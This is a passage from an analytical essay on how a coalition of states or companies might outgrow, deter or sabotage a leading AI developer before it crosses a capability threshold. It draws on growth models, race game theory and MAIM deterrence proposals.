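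The difference is larger when the leader is further ahead of each member. In the five-state example, the leader has 40% of the power and the other four states have 15% each. Suppose that capability matches these shares and that the threshold is three times the leader's present level. Four separate members would then need an α of about 2.5. At that value, the leader, with 2.7 times the capability of each member, could claim almost 12 times as many resources as any one of them. Under the pooled accounting, the members would need an α of about 1.3. A merged coalition would start with 60% of the capability against the leader's 40% and would win at any α.

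### What merging would mean for real developers

In this model, companies that buy chips together but train their own AI systems are growing separately, as are governments that coordinate their purchases but each fund a national laboratory. A merger would create one laboratory, with one set of researchers and one frontier system. Partners that share their methods with each other are somewhere in between, because they share discoveries but duplicate the training.

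Langley's starting values happen to resemble the gap between the top two AI companies. By Epoch AI's estimates, OpenAI used about 1.1 times as much compute as Google DeepMind in December 2025. If compute stood for capability and α were 1, none of OpenAI's four main rivals would overtake it by growing separately, although together they had 2.5 times its compute. If they merged into one company, they would start far ahead. However, the result for separate growth depends on which of the top two companies is ahead, and that is uncertain.

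A merger would also fail against the United States as a whole. All other countries combined have about 28% of world compute, so even a single project joining them all would start behind and stay behind under the model's rules. The model leaves out copying, so it probably overstates how far ahead a leader with more compute would stay. It also doesn't cover how members would pool what they know.

The value of α is also unknown. It depends on how readily capability brings in money, chips and electricity, and neither Langley nor ninjahawk estimates it from such data. Investors may reward a leader disproportionately for its lead, which would mean a high α. A government that allocates chips or electricity by criteria other than capability could keep α low. Separate coalition members need an α above 1 to win as a bloc, so in this model, policies that spread resources evenly would make it harder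 for them to win, though they would also slow the growth of the leader's advantage.

### Backing one member, or slowing the leader

Two weaker actors can still win at α = 1 without a full merger if one gives all its resources to the other. The giver stays at 1.0, while the recipient reaches the threshold of 3 when the leader has reached only about 2.1.

This is the most severe form of displacement. When the favoured member crosses the threshold, the partner has a third of the favoured member's capability, and the favoured member then grows super-exponentially. The partner would therefore need joint control over the favoured member's system before handing over its own resources.

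The coalition can also restrict the leader's resources while growing its own. In Langley's example at α = 1, cutting the leader's resources by about 11% is enough for members working separately to reach the threshold at the same time as the leader, even if they gain none of what the leader loses. In the five-state example with α = 1, the cut has to be about 60%. These figures assume that the cut begins at once and lasts until someone crosses the threshold. A coalition of near-equals may need only a mild embargo to overtake the leader, while a coalition of much weaker states needs a severe one.

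With both methods, a coalition member still crosses the threshold. To prevent any crossing, the members would have to stop growing too. If they stopped alone, the leader would keep growing and take a rising share of the pool, and the formula shows how exposed that would leave them.

### Crossing first does not always stop the leader

So far, a coalition has counted as successful if it crosses the threshold before the leader or at the same time. But in a tie, the leader has crossed too, and if the coalition wins by a narrow margin, the leader may cross moments later.

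The winner can keep the leader out only if its growth after crossing absorbs the common pool before the leader crosses. The table applies this stricter test to the two-member example, assuming that β falls abruptly from 0.5 to −0.3 once an actor crosses.

| How the two members grow | Lowest α to cross first or tie | Lowest α to keep the leader below T for good |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled, with each member required to reach T | 0.64 | 0.86 |
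| Separately | 1.18 | 1.38 |
| Merged | any α | 0.43 |

These numbers also come from the recalculation, and they would change with a different β or with a gradual threshold like ninjahawk's instead of an abrupt one. But the stricter test always requires more than a tie, and even a merged coalition can fail it if α is low enough, because the leader then keeps a substantial share of the resources however far ahead the coalition gets.

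The distinction matters most if crossing the threshold risks losing control of the AI. In that case, two actors crossing within weeks of each other is worse than one crossing alone, and a coalition that joins the race doubles the number of dangerous projects.

### Noise, newcomers and separate resources

The calculations above leave out luck, so the side with even a tiny advantage always wins. ninjahawk added random noise to a contest between two actors, one of which started 10% ahead, and ran 300 trials at each noise level. The initial leader won every trial at the lowest level, 74% at a moderate level and 47% at the highest. Because research is unpredictable, including some noise seems more realistic than including none.

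Noise could make the number of members matter again. If luck made nine actors equally likely to cross first, there would be an 89% chance that the first belonged to an eight-member coalition. The members would not need to merge, but they would not know in advance which one would cross first. The post reported that one actor ended up dominant in every noisy trial. Langley has since withdrawn the claim that noise never prevents a singleton, so the outcome with noise is less certain than the post suggests.

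Newcomers can also unseat a leader before it crosses the threshold. When new competitors arrived at random at a rate of 0.01 per unit of time, the leader survived in 99% of trials. That share fell to 88% at a rate of 0.25, 48% at 1.0, and zero at 6.31. A coalition could therefore, in principle, pay for new laboratories instead of strengthening its existing ones, although that would put more actors close to the threshold.

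After the leader crosses the threshold, a newcomer has almost no chance of displacing it. A newcomer entering at the moment of crossing had to start with 3 times the leader's original capability. One entering about 1.1 units of time later needed 19 times that capability, and one entering 3.2 units after the crossing needed more than a million times.

Having more competitors does delay the leader. ninjahawk fitted a formula to the time one actor takes to get ten times ahead of the rest, and found that doubling the number of competitors nearly doubles that time, while doubling the leader's initial advantage shortens it by only about 10%. If the coalition has another way of stopping the leader, such as an agreement that takes years to negotiate, the delay might be more useful than the race itself.

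Separating the actors' resources still leaves the stronger one far ahead. In one set of runs with a fully shared pool, the stronger of two actors ended with about 265,000 times the other's capability. With no shared resources, the ratio was still about 1,100. Separate supplies stop the leader from taking the weaker actor's resources, but the leader still reaches the threshold first using its own. A group of states that builds an independent chip supply but takes no action against the leader therefore protects its own growth without stopping the leader from crossing the threshold.

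ninjahawk concludes that lasting coexistence requires one actor to be incapable of ever reaching the region where β is negative. That isn't enough. If only one actor is incapable, the other crosses and outgrows it. For nobody to run away in this fashion, every actor has to stay below the threshold, as they would under verified limits that apply to all.

The last simulations compared three cooperation rules, with 50 trials each: nobody cooperated, everyone behind the leader always pooled against it, or actors cooperated only while it benefited them. One actor became dominant in every trial, and the average time it took to get ten times ahead was 10.09 units under all three rules. ninjahawk concludes that cooperation changes the winner without delaying the result. But if pooling brought down one leader after another, the average time should change at least slightly. Identical averages to two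 decimal places suggest that the cooperation rules may have had little effect on these runs, so the runs are weak evidence that cooperation is futile.

### Whether AI progress follows the growth law

Langley also looked for super-exponential growth in data on AI progress and found none. This could mean that AI has not yet reached the threshold T, below which the model predicts no such growth, or that there is no level at which β turns negative.

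AI progress has nevertheless sped up. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* uses the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. In its best-fitting trend, the top score rose by about 8 points a year before 8 April 2024 and by about 15 points a year afterwards. The acceleration is fairly certain, but its size and timing are less so. The 90% interval runs from 1.3 to 3.1 times for the size of the speed-up and from March 2023 to August 2024 for its date.

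In super-exponential growth, the growth rate keeps rising. With β at −0.3 and a constant share of resources, an actor's percentage growth rate doubles each time its capability rises tenfold. A single acceleration from one steady rate to another would not keep raising the growth rate.

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted eight possible curves to earlier data on four measures of progress and checked their predictions against later results. One was a hyperbola that reaches infinity at a fixed date, as growth does when β is negative. Three of the four measures showed acceleration. On those three, the best fit was a pair of straight lines, one for reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, and one for other models. The line for reasoning models was two to three times as steep. Several faster-than-linear curves also did well on individual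 measures, so the test could not settle the exact growth rate. The measures that accelerated were concentrated in mathematics and programming, where developers can check answers automatically and train on the results.

Using data up to September 2026, Epoch AI finds that the top score has risen in a straight line, by 14 points a year, since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024. Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released in June 2026, set the latest record in those data and scored within a point of the line. If the break in 2024 had been the start of super-exponential growth, scores would probably have begun to curve above the line by then.

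That inference depends on the scale. *General capability*, an essay on measuring AI progress, compares the index to IQ, where the value of a point depends on modelling assumptions. This casts doubt on any attempt to read a growth law directly from the index. If Langley's S were the index score itself, a straight line would mean β = 1, with steeply diminishing returns. If each additional point multiplied S by a fixed factor, the same line would mean β = 0 and exponential growth. Both readings also assume constant resources, but developers have been adding chips throughout the period, so some of the growth that seems to come from capability building on itself may come from more hardware.

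More recent evidence comes from inside one company. Globaia reports that METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, estimated in November 2026 that progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled in speed. The estimate includes unreleased models that the public index leaves out, and METR acknowledged that the public has to rely heavily on its judgement. If AI systems caused the doubling, that would be a sign of the feedback that the growth law assumes, but it would not show that each further gain in capability speeds up progress again.

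There are also theoretical reasons to doubt a negative β. Thorstad's *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024) argues that philosophers who predict runaway self-improvement rely on growth assumptions they have not supported. Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) finds that growth towards infinity at a finite date is harder to achieve than recent economic models suggest. It also describes growth that is faster than exponential but never becomes infinite, which Langley's constant negative β excludes. The time AI takes to complete one loop, from better systems to better research and back, is especially important.

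Growth below the threshold determines the order in which actors reach T, so none of this affects that order, but it does affect what happens to the loser. Suppose β stays at 0.5 throughout and α is 1. The merged two-member coalition would still reach 3 first, but the leader would also reach 3 by the time the coalition reached about 9. Without super-exponential growth, then, outgrowing the leader gives the coalition a threefold advantage, but the leader can still cross the threshold. The coalition would have to use that advantage to stop the leader by some other means.

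## What makes the leader race or stop

A coalition that cannot outgrow the leader may still change what the leader gains by continuing. Researchers have modelled the choice to race or stop as a game in which each developer weighs the prize for finishing first against the risk that a rushed system escapes control. Most of these models have only two players, so they treat the whole coalition as a single actor.

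### Trading safety for speed

Most of this work starts from *Racing to the Precipice* (2016) by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, which allows any number of teams. Each team has a fixed capability and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest capability minus safety wins. The probability that the winner's AI is safe equals the winner's safety level. A team gets 1 if it wins safely, 0 if the winner's AI causes a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival wins safely, where e is enmity. Enmity runs from 0, for a team that doesn't mind who wins, to 1, for a team that considers a rival's victory as bad as a disaster.

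Suppose the teams can see each other's capabilities and the leader is ahead of the runner-up by Δ. If the leader chooses safety s, the runner-up can win only by cutting its own safety below s − Δ. Winning would then be worth at most s − Δ to the runner-up, while letting the leader win is worth (1 − e)s, where e is the enmity between the teams. The runner-up has no reason to undercut the leader as long as e × s is no more than Δ. The leader can choose a safety level of Δ/e without being undercut, or full safety if its lead is larger than the enmity.

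More information about capabilities makes the race more dangerous on average. Suppose capabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and enmity is 1. If no team knows any capability, even its own, each of n teams chooses a safety level of 1/n, which is 50% with two teams and 20% with five. If every team knows every capability, the winner's average safety level falls to 1/(n + 1), or 33% and 17%.

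Merging the followers into one team reduces the number of racers, but it can also raise the followers' capability to the leader's level. The table below applies the model's rules to the five-state example, with visible capabilities and enmity set to 1. A merged team's capability is assumed to be the sum of its members' capabilities.

| Followers that merge | Leader's capability | Strongest rival's capability | Gap | Risk of disaster |
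|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.40 | 0.15 | 0.25 | 75% |
| Two | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 90% |
| Three | 0.40 | 0.45 | 0.05 | 95% |
| All four | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.20 | 80% |

Even if all four merge, the risk is higher than before, because the merged project's lead is smaller than the leader's was. The exact percentages depend on an arbitrary choice of scale, in which giving up all precautions counts as much as one unit of capability. If capabilities are hidden and the merged team is no stronger than any other, going from five teams to two instead cuts the risk from 80% to 50%. A coalition that merges to race therefore makes a disaster more likely if it ends up nearly level with the leader and both sides know it.

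### When the leader would rather pause

In the 2016 model, a disaster is never worse than losing to a bitter enemy. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, drop that assumption and ask when a state would pause out of self-interest. Their preprint has not been peer-reviewed, and two of its seven authors are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns to prohibit superintelligence.

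The model has a leader and one follower, and each either races or pauses. It uses these quantities:

- Δ is the leader's capability advantage, with 0 meaning parity.
- σ measures how much luck affects who wins.
- s is the safety level. It is 1 for a player that pauses and 0.85 for one that races, so a racer that wins has a 15% chance of causing a catastrophe.
- W is the winner's advantage. A safe win is worth 1, and a rival's safe win is worth 1 − W.
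- C is the cost of a catastrophe to each player, measured against the value of a safe win. It can be greater than 1.
- P is the leader's chance of winning if both players make the same choice, and equals 1 / (1 + exp(−Δ/σ)).
- B is the boost from racing, (1 − s)/σ.
- P_R is the leader's chance of winning if it races while the follower pauses, and equals P / (P + (1 − P) × exp(−B)).

The 15% is a judgement based on surveys of AI researchers. In one survey of over 2,700 researchers, between 38% and 51% gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes this severe.

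Suppose the follower pauses. The leader's expected payoff from pausing is P + (1 − P)(1 − W). If it races, its expected payoff is

P_R × (s − (1 − s)C) + (1 − P_R)(1 − W)

Pausing is at least as good when

C ≥ W/(1 − s) × (1 − P/P_R) − 1

The definition of P_R makes 1 − P/P_R equal to (1 − P)(1 − exp(−B)), so the leader's condition for pausing becomes

C ≥ W/(1 − s) × (1 − exp(−B)) × (1 − P) − 1

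Only the last factor, the leader's chance of losing, depends on the capability gap. A leader that is further ahead is less likely to lose, so the prospect of a less severe catastrophe is enough to make it pause.

If the follower races, the leader needs a stronger reason to pause:

C ≥ sW/(1 − s) × (exp(B) − 1) × (1 − P) − 1

The follower's two conditions are the same, except that P replaces 1 − P, because P is the follower's chance of losing.

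In an example with W = 1, σ = 0.1, a gap of 0.1 and C = 2, the leader wins 73% of the time if both players make the same choice, and 92% if it races alone. The payoffs are as follows, with the leader's first.

| | Follower pauses | Follower races |
|---|---|---|
| Leader pauses | 0.73, 0.27 | 0.19, 0.34 |
| Leader races | 0.51, −0.20 | 0.32, −0.07 |

The leader would rather pause if it could count on the follower to pause too. But the follower does better by racing whatever the leader does. If the leader pauses, racing raises the follower's chance of winning from 27% to 62%. The leader expects the follower to race, so it races as well, and both end up worse off than if both had paused. If the follower is the coalition, its own temptation to overtake the leader prevents the pause.

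The next table shows how the outcome changes with the gap, again for W = 1 and σ = 0.1. Roussel and colleagues call the four outcomes Preemption, Trust, Subversion and Safe Harmony. The Trust column describes an assurance game.

| Gap | Leader's chance of winning if both choose alike | Both race (Preemption) | Either outcome is stable (Trust) | Leader pauses, follower races (Subversion) | Both pause (Safe Harmony) |
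|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | C below 1.6 | 1.6 to 8.9 | never | above 8.9 |
| 0.1 | 73% | C below 2.8 | 2.8 to 4.3 | never | above 4.3 |
| 0.2 | 88% | C below 1.4 | never | 1.4 to 3.6 | above 3.6 |
| 0.3 | 95% | never | never | C below 3.9 | above 3.9 |

When a coalition catches up with the leader, it has less to gain by cutting corners, so a mutual pause becomes possible even if a catastrophe would do less harm. But the pause then depends on trust over a much wider range of harm levels. With a gap of 0.2 between the two sides, a harm of 4 is enough to make both pause without any trust. At parity, the same harm leaves them in an assurance game, where each side pauses only if it trusts the other to pause too.

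A smaller winner's advantage (W) makes pausing easier. At parity, lowering W from 1 to 0.7 reduces the cost at which a mutual pause becomes stable from 1.6 to 0.8. Raising σ from 0.1 to 0.2 has almost the same effect, because the outcome then depends more on luck and less on speed. Roussel and colleagues describe σ as uncertainty about whether superintelligence is possible at all, but in their formulas one of the two players always builds it.

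In the model, a mutual pause means that both players keep developing with full precautions until one of them, most likely the leader, crosses the threshold safely. The pause therefore doesn't prevent the crossing. A strong leader pauses readily because it loses little by doing so.

The leader would need a stronger reason to keep to a complete halt. Suppose both sides stopped and the leader valued that outcome at half a safe win. If it broke the halt, it would be certain to win, with an expected payoff of 0.85 − 0.15C. It would therefore keep to the halt only if C were at least 2.3, however far ahead it was. If it valued the halt no more than a rival's safe win, C would have to be at least 5.7.

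Nobody has measured C for any government. Roussel and colleagues argue that states increasingly see the cost as high, citing open letters, opinion polls and the AI safety institutes that governments have founded since 2023. These are signs of growing concern, but they don't show whether any state puts the cost at 1, 3 or 9 times the value of winning. A government can also run an institute that tests models while continuing to race.

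### Why a larger disaster may not deter

Two papers from RAND, an American policy research organisation, model the same choice for the United States and China. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) lets each country develop artificial general intelligence (AGI) at a baseline speed or accelerate. It defines AGI as AI that can replace human thinking on most economic and military tasks. The country that builds AGI first gets a payoff of A, and the other gets B. If either accelerates, both lose c. If only one accelerates, the other still has a chance x, below one half, of finishing first.

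A country that accelerates alone raises its chance of winning from 0.5 to 1 − x. It therefore expects to gain (0.5 − x)(A − B), at a cost of c. If the gain is larger than c, the game is a prisoner's dilemma. If c is larger, it is an assurance game, which Abraham and colleagues call a coordination game.

Suppose A is 10, B is 2 and x is 0.2. The gain from accelerating alone is then 2.4, so the countries race if the harm from a catastrophe, c, is 1, and restraint is stable if c is 4. But a country that expects its rival to accelerate will suffer c whatever it does, so it still gains 2.4 by accelerating too, even if c is 400. A high c therefore makes restraint possible but never rules out a race.

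Roussel and colleagues reach a different result because, in their model, the risk depends only on the safety of whoever wins. A leader that pauses and still wins prevents the catastrophe, so it may pause even against a racing rival if the catastrophe would be bad enough. In the model of Abraham and colleagues, one accelerating country is enough to cause the full harm, so pausing alone achieves nothing. It therefore matters a great deal to the coalition whether the winner can stop everyone else from building a dangerous system afterwards, because that determines whether a careful leader can protect the world from a careless follower.

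Abraham and colleagues also let the countries choose repeatedly, with some chance that AGI arrives in each round. Holding back at a fixed speed is then stable if it earns enough more per round than accelerating alone. With A, B and x as before and c at 1, the required margin is 0.16 per round if AGI has a 10% chance of arriving in each round, and 1.4 if the chance is 50%. A coalition could supply some of that margin, for instance by selling the leader goods or services only while it holds back, but the required margin grows as AGI gets closer.

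Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, starts from a one-round game in which mutual cooperation produces the most economic growth but the equilibrium is mutual sabotage. Adding powerful new weapons, repeated rounds or the option of a preemptive strike makes the rivalry worse in Root's models. Repeated rounds can support cooperation in the other RAND paper, so repetition does not reliably reduce rivalry. In Root's models, conditions for cooperation appear only when both countries share accumulating risks.

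In Root's game, sabotage is a bad outcome that both sides end up in, whereas MAIM relies on the threat of sabotage to keep both sides from racing. Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* proposes mutual restraint and resilience instead of threats of preventive war.

Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, takes the problem of the shared cost furthest. His two players are already racing, and each decides when to deploy. Let V be the value of AGI, π the chance that it is safe, I the cost of deploying it and D the cost of a disaster to each player. Write f for the follower's share of the value. The payoffs are

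Leader: (1 − f)πV − (1 − π)D − I

Follower: fπV − (1 − π)D

The expected cost of disaster, (1 − π)D, appears in both lines. It therefore drops out when a player compares leading with following, and leading is better whenever V is above

I / ((1 − 2f)π)

For deployment to be worthwhile in itself, the leader's payoff has to be above zero, which requires V to be above

(I + (1 − π)D) / ((1 − f)π)

Suppose π is 80%, I is 10, D is 100 and the winner takes everything, so f is 0. A player prefers leading to following when V is above 12.5, but deployment has a positive expected value only when V is above 37.5. Tan calls the range between 12.5 and 37.5 the "suicide region". At a V of 25, for example, the leader expects to lose 10 and the follower expects to lose 20, so both players try to deploy first even though they expect to lose. If D doubles to 200, the expected losses rise to 30 and 40, and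 leading is still better by 10.

The region is now wider, because deployment is not worthwhile until V reaches 62.5. Tan concludes that greater danger does not slow the race. He predicts that a limited AI disaster would not slow it either, because the prize for winning would stay the same.

The region exists when D is greater than I·f / ((1 − 2f)(1 − π)), as Kapelko (2026) shows in *A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race*. Tan's printed condition is incorrect because it does not follow from his two thresholds. If the winner takes everything, any risk of disaster is enough for the region to exist.

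The comparison with following assumes that if one player waits, the other deploys. If both waited, each would get 0, which is better than losing 10 when V is 25. Tan's players are therefore in much the same position as the two countries in RAND's coordination game when each has concluded that the other will accelerate. His result shows why frightening the leader may not stop it, but it does not show that the leader would keep going even if it were sure that nobody else would cross.

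A leader that believes its own AI is safer than its rivals' has a further reason to hurry. If it gives itself an 80% chance of safety and the follower 70%, then letting the follower win adds 10 to its expected loss from disaster when D is 100. That cancels everything the leader would otherwise expect to lose by deploying, so it would deploy at any positive V. Here a larger D makes the race worse, because each player wants to protect the world from the other's AI. The effect reverses if the leader thinks the coalition is the safer developer. If it gave the coalition a 90% chance of safety instead of 70%, the value at which it deploys would rise from 0 to 25.

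### Whether the race is a prisoner's dilemma

Some writers expect any agreement to collapse. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in 2024 that arms control would be very unstable because falling months behind could mean falling behind for good. Hunter Ash, a commentator, argues that deterrence works for nuclear weapons but not for AI, because a state can build nuclear weapons and keep them in reserve, while building a superintelligence is the same act as using it and rivals cannot retaliate afterwards. Ash says cooperation would require a chance of catastrophe "well north of 50%".

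The essay *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma*, which quotes both of them, replies with a simple game. If nobody builds superintelligence, both sides get 0. Winning is as good as losing is bad, and if both race, each has an even chance of winning. The winner loses control with probability q, and that would be a catastrophe for both sides.

The table below shows one side's payoffs when winning is worth 1, losing is worth −1 and a catastrophe is worth −9.

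| Outcome | q = 5% | q = 20% |
|---|---|---|
| Both pause | 0 | 0 |
| It races alone | 0.50 | −1.00 |
| Both race | −0.45 | −1.80 |
| It pauses alone | −1.40 | −2.60 |

If the chance of catastrophe, q, is 5%, racing is better whatever the other side does, as Aschenbrenner and Ash expect. If q is 20%, pausing is better if the other side pauses, so the game is a stag hunt. The game changes when racing alone has an expected value of 0. If a catastrophe is d times as bad as winning is good, this happens when q is 1/(1 + d), or 10% in the example. Ash's figure of 50% applies only if a catastrophe is exactly as bad as winning is good.

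How bad it is to lose does not affect that tipping point, because nobody loses when both sides pause, but it does affect how confident each side must be that the other will pause. When q is 20% and losing is worth −1, a side should pause if it thinks the other is at least 44% likely to pause. If losing is worth −3, that threshold rises to 62%. Fear of being left behind can therefore break an agreement even when the game is a stag hunt.

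Readers objected that winning might be worth far more than the essay assumes. A leader might hope to shape the whole future, or to live much longer with the help of superintelligence, and either hope would raise the tipping point. The author replied that government decision-makers don't consider life extension, although the heads of AI companies might. Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Elon Musk have both put the chance of catastrophe at 10% or more. The essay treats this as evidence that cooperation is possible by the companies' own estimates. But these estimates are weak evidence about the leader's choice, because a company head may think the danger comes mainly from rivals, which in Tan's model is a reason to go faster.

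In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman argue that the belief that motivates a race to superintelligence is also a reason not to race. If superintelligence would give a state a decisive strategic advantage, its rivals have reason to attack before it succeeds, and the system may be too powerful for its builders to control. They regard the race as a trust problem rather than a prisoner's dilemma. In *AI as a Trojan horse race*, Grace (2026) doubts that going fast is clearly good even for a selfish actor. If it isn't, a leader might have reason to slow down even without any promise from its rivals.

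The dispute is therefore mostly about how likely catastrophe is and how much the prize is worth. If the chance of catastrophe is low or the prize is very valuable, the leader stops only if someone changes its payoffs. Otherwise, convincing it that others will stop may be enough. A coalition that doesn't know how the leader weighs the risk against the prize should prepare to do both.

### Sharing the prize and punishing the crossing

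Tan examines two ways to change the payoffs. One is to guarantee the follower a share of the prize, which narrows the difference between winning and losing. In the numerical example with a D of 100, a 40% share closes the gap between the two thresholds, so neither player would deploy at an expected loss. The leader would have to give up 40% of the value of AGI, and the follower would have to believe it would get its share after losing the race.

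The other way is to impose a penalty that falls on the leader alone. In Tan's scheme, the leader deposits money before it deploys and forfeits it if its AI is unsafe. To make the leader wait as long as society would want, the deposit has to be twice the cost of the disaster, which Tan accepts is impossible for a global catastrophe. But he also suggests that a developer forfeit the deposit whenever it deploys without an independent safety certificate, even if nothing goes wrong, and his formula does not account for this. A penalty that is certain can be much smaller. In the example, a certain penalty of 20 deters the leader from deploying at an expected loss, while a penalty that applies only after a disaster has to be 100. A coalition that wants to use sanctions should therefore impose them whenever the leader crosses the threshold, rather than only after a disaster.

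In Tan's model, inspections help while both players are far from AGI, because a leader that can see its rival is years behind has no need to rush. Near the end of the race, inspections can backfire, because a follower that sees the leader is about to succeed may deploy an unsafe system in desperation. Tan therefore recommends combining inspections with a shared prize.

Kapelko proposes a voluntary scheme in which an intermediary helps laboratories share chips and data, charges them a fee and spends it on safety research. Safer AI would lower the value at which deployment becomes worthwhile until the dangerous range disappears. The scheme depends on research that improves safety without improving capability, because more capable AI would speed up the race.

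### What changes with more than two players

Apart from *Racing to the Precipice*, the main results here come from two-player models. Roussel and colleagues defend the two-player assumption by noting that few states have the computing power and talent to compete. They expect extra players would leave less room for a pause. Tan argues that the harm from a disaster would still cancel out with more players, because all of them would suffer it.

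The winner has to give up much more of the prize when it has several rivals. If we extend Tan's example to five equal players, each of the four losers would need about 18% of the prize to remove the incentive to deploy at an expected loss. The winner would keep only 27%, compared with 60% when it has a single rival. If the coalition could act as one player, its members could divide the 40% that a single rival would get, but they would first have to agree on the shares and make sure that none of them raced alone.

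Reassuring the leader is harder too, because it has to believe that every coalition member capable of crossing the threshold will stop. One member with a secret project can give the leader a reason to race. Limits that bind the coalition's own members therefore protect the weak members from the strong ones and also remove the leader's best argument for going first.

The table below sets out what a coalition can change and how the leader would respond in these models.

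| What the coalition changes | How it could do so | Effect on the leader |
|---|---|---|
| The leader's probability of winning | Catch up with the leader | Pushes it towards racing in the model of Roussel and colleagues, because a narrow lead makes pausing riskier |
| The extra chance of winning that the leader gets by racing | Withhold the chips it needs to speed up | Pushes it towards stopping |
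| The cost of catastrophe, as the leader sees it | Share evidence of danger | Pushes it towards stopping if it expects others to stop; has no effect in Tan's model if it expects a rival to cross anyway; pushes it towards racing if it also thinks its own AI is safer |
| The value of the prize | Claim a share of the gains, or refuse to trade with a leader that crosses | Pushes it towards stopping |
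| The cost of losing | Guarantee the leader a share of the gains and its security if another actor crosses | Pushes it towards stopping, or reduces the trust it needs in order to stop |
| The penalty for crossing | Impose sanctions on the leader as soon as it crosses | Pushes it towards stopping, if it expects the coalition to carry them out |

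## Deterring the leader by threat of sabotage

Sanctions may not stop a leader that has already crossed the threshold, because it may no longer need anyone's trade. A coalition can instead threaten to disable the leader's project before it gets that far. For the threat to work, the coalition has to prefer striking to letting the project finish, and the leader has to prefer holding back to risking a strike.

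### When a state would strike

A preventive attack is one a state makes now because it expects the target to become too strong later. The political scientists James Fearon and Robert Powell traced such wars to a commitment problem. Both sides would do better with a peaceful deal, but once the rising state is stronger, nothing forces it to keep its promises. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) applies this reasoning to AI and cites Powell for the point that a shift in power can lead to war even when each side knows exactly what the other wants and can do.

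Let L be the loss a state expects from the leader's rise, s the chance that a strike prevents it, and K the cost of striking, including any retaliation. If the state does nothing, it expects to lose L. If it strikes, it pays K and still loses L when the strike fails, so it expects to lose K + (1 − s)L. Striking is better when

s × L > K

Moderate doubts about the threat from the leader can be enough to stop a rival from striking, because they lower L. Patell and Guest point out that a rival might doubt that AI can give anyone a decisive strategic advantage, that the leader is on track to get one, or that the leader would use it to threaten the rival's survival. Suppose a state counts losing its independence as a harm of 100, and thinks each of these three things is 80% likely, given the ones before it. L is then about 51. If a strike has a 30% chance of working and does the state a harm of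 10, the state strikes, because the strike would prevent an expected harm of about 15 (30% of 51). If the state puts each chance at 65% instead, L falls to about 27 and a strike would prevent an expected harm of only about 8, so the state doesn't strike.

A strike that only delays the leader prevents less of the loss. A six-month delay helps a coalition a lot if it is about to conclude an agreement or catch up, but much less if it has no plan for using the time.

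Deterrence also depends on what rivals can see. In a 2014 model by Alexandre Debs and Nuno Monteiro, the threat of preventive war deters a state from arming if its rivals can observe the build-up. If they can't, they may attack a state that isn't arming.

### When the leader would hold back

Let G be what the leader gains by crossing the threshold instead of holding back, and a the chance that the coalition strikes. Let F be the harm a strike does to the leader on top of stopping the project, such as wrecked equipment and wasted money. A leader that goes ahead gains G unless a strike succeeds, and suffers F whenever a strike comes. It does better to hold back when

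a × F ≥ (1 − a × s) × G

Suppose G is 100 and F is 20. If one state is certain to strike and has a 30% chance of success, the leader still expects to gain 50 (70 − 20), so it isn't deterred. If five such states all strike and their chances of success are independent, the chance that all five fail is 0.7⁵, or about 17%. The leader then expects to lose about 3 (17 − 20), so it holds back.

But the leader has to be about 97% sure that the strikes will come. If it puts the chance at 90%, it expects to gain 7 and goes ahead. Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, notes that China has issued many "final warnings" that came to nothing, so the United States might take a serious threat for a bluff. (ASI is artificial superintelligence.)

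The coalition cannot simply threaten a more harmful strike. Such a strike would raise F, which helps to deter the leader, but it would also invite harsher retaliation, which raises K and makes the threat harder to believe.

The coalition's own AI projects affect G, because a leader that expects a rival to cross if it holds back has more to gain by going first. Delaney thinks China would probably provoke escalation if it sabotaged American AI while racing ahead itself. If China offered to limit its own development too, the United States would be more willing to negotiate a slowdown. Such limits would also help prevent anyone from crossing, because sabotage that restrains only the leader makes it easier for the second-place developer to cross instead.

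### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

Under the MAIM regime that Hendrycks and colleagues describe, a single capable rival that sees an unacceptable risk can trigger a response without a vote or a treaty.

The clearest case for deterrence is what Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, call an intelligence recursion, in which AI systems carry out AI research without people. It could turn a small lead into an overwhelming one, or produce a system that nobody controls. Even the leader's allies would have reason to worry about losing control, so they could have a motive to intervene as well as its enemies.

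The response is supposed to escalate in steps, from espionage and covert sabotage to open cyberattacks and, only as a last resort, physical attacks on data centres. The early steps require less of the attacker and give both sides time to negotiate.

Under MAIM, the coalition threatens to stop the project before it succeeds, rather than to retaliate after an attack as in nuclear deterrence. The coalition therefore doesn't need to survive a first strike. Hendrycks and Khoja add that the risk of sabotage can deter a leader even if the leader would never learn who was responsible.

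The regime is stable only if rivals can see one another's projects, can disable them, and know roughly what would provoke a response. Governments can influence all three conditions. Barnett and Scher suggest that states could allow each other more monitoring, as the Treaty on Open Skies did for military activities, or dismantle data centres so that a secret advance would take longer. Security at AI projects would need to be good enough to keep out terrorists but weak enough to let rival states monitor the projects and intervene. Nuclear deterrence has needed similar upkeep, and Barnett and Scher give the example of the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which limited missile defences that might have undermined it.

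Delaney breaks the forecast that MAIM will arise into three claims and gives each a probability.

- China will expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone builds superintelligence (70%).
- If so, China will take action that delays American AI development by at least six months (60%).
- The United States will then back down instead of risking a world war (60%).

These probabilities multiply to about 25%. They are one researcher's judgements, and Delaney recognises that the last two are connected, because China is less likely to act if it expects the United States to escalate. The estimate also covers only one deterring state, China. If Russia shared China's fears and were just as likely to act, independently of China, the chance that at least one acted would be 84%, and the overall figure would rise to 35%.

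### What more members do to the odds

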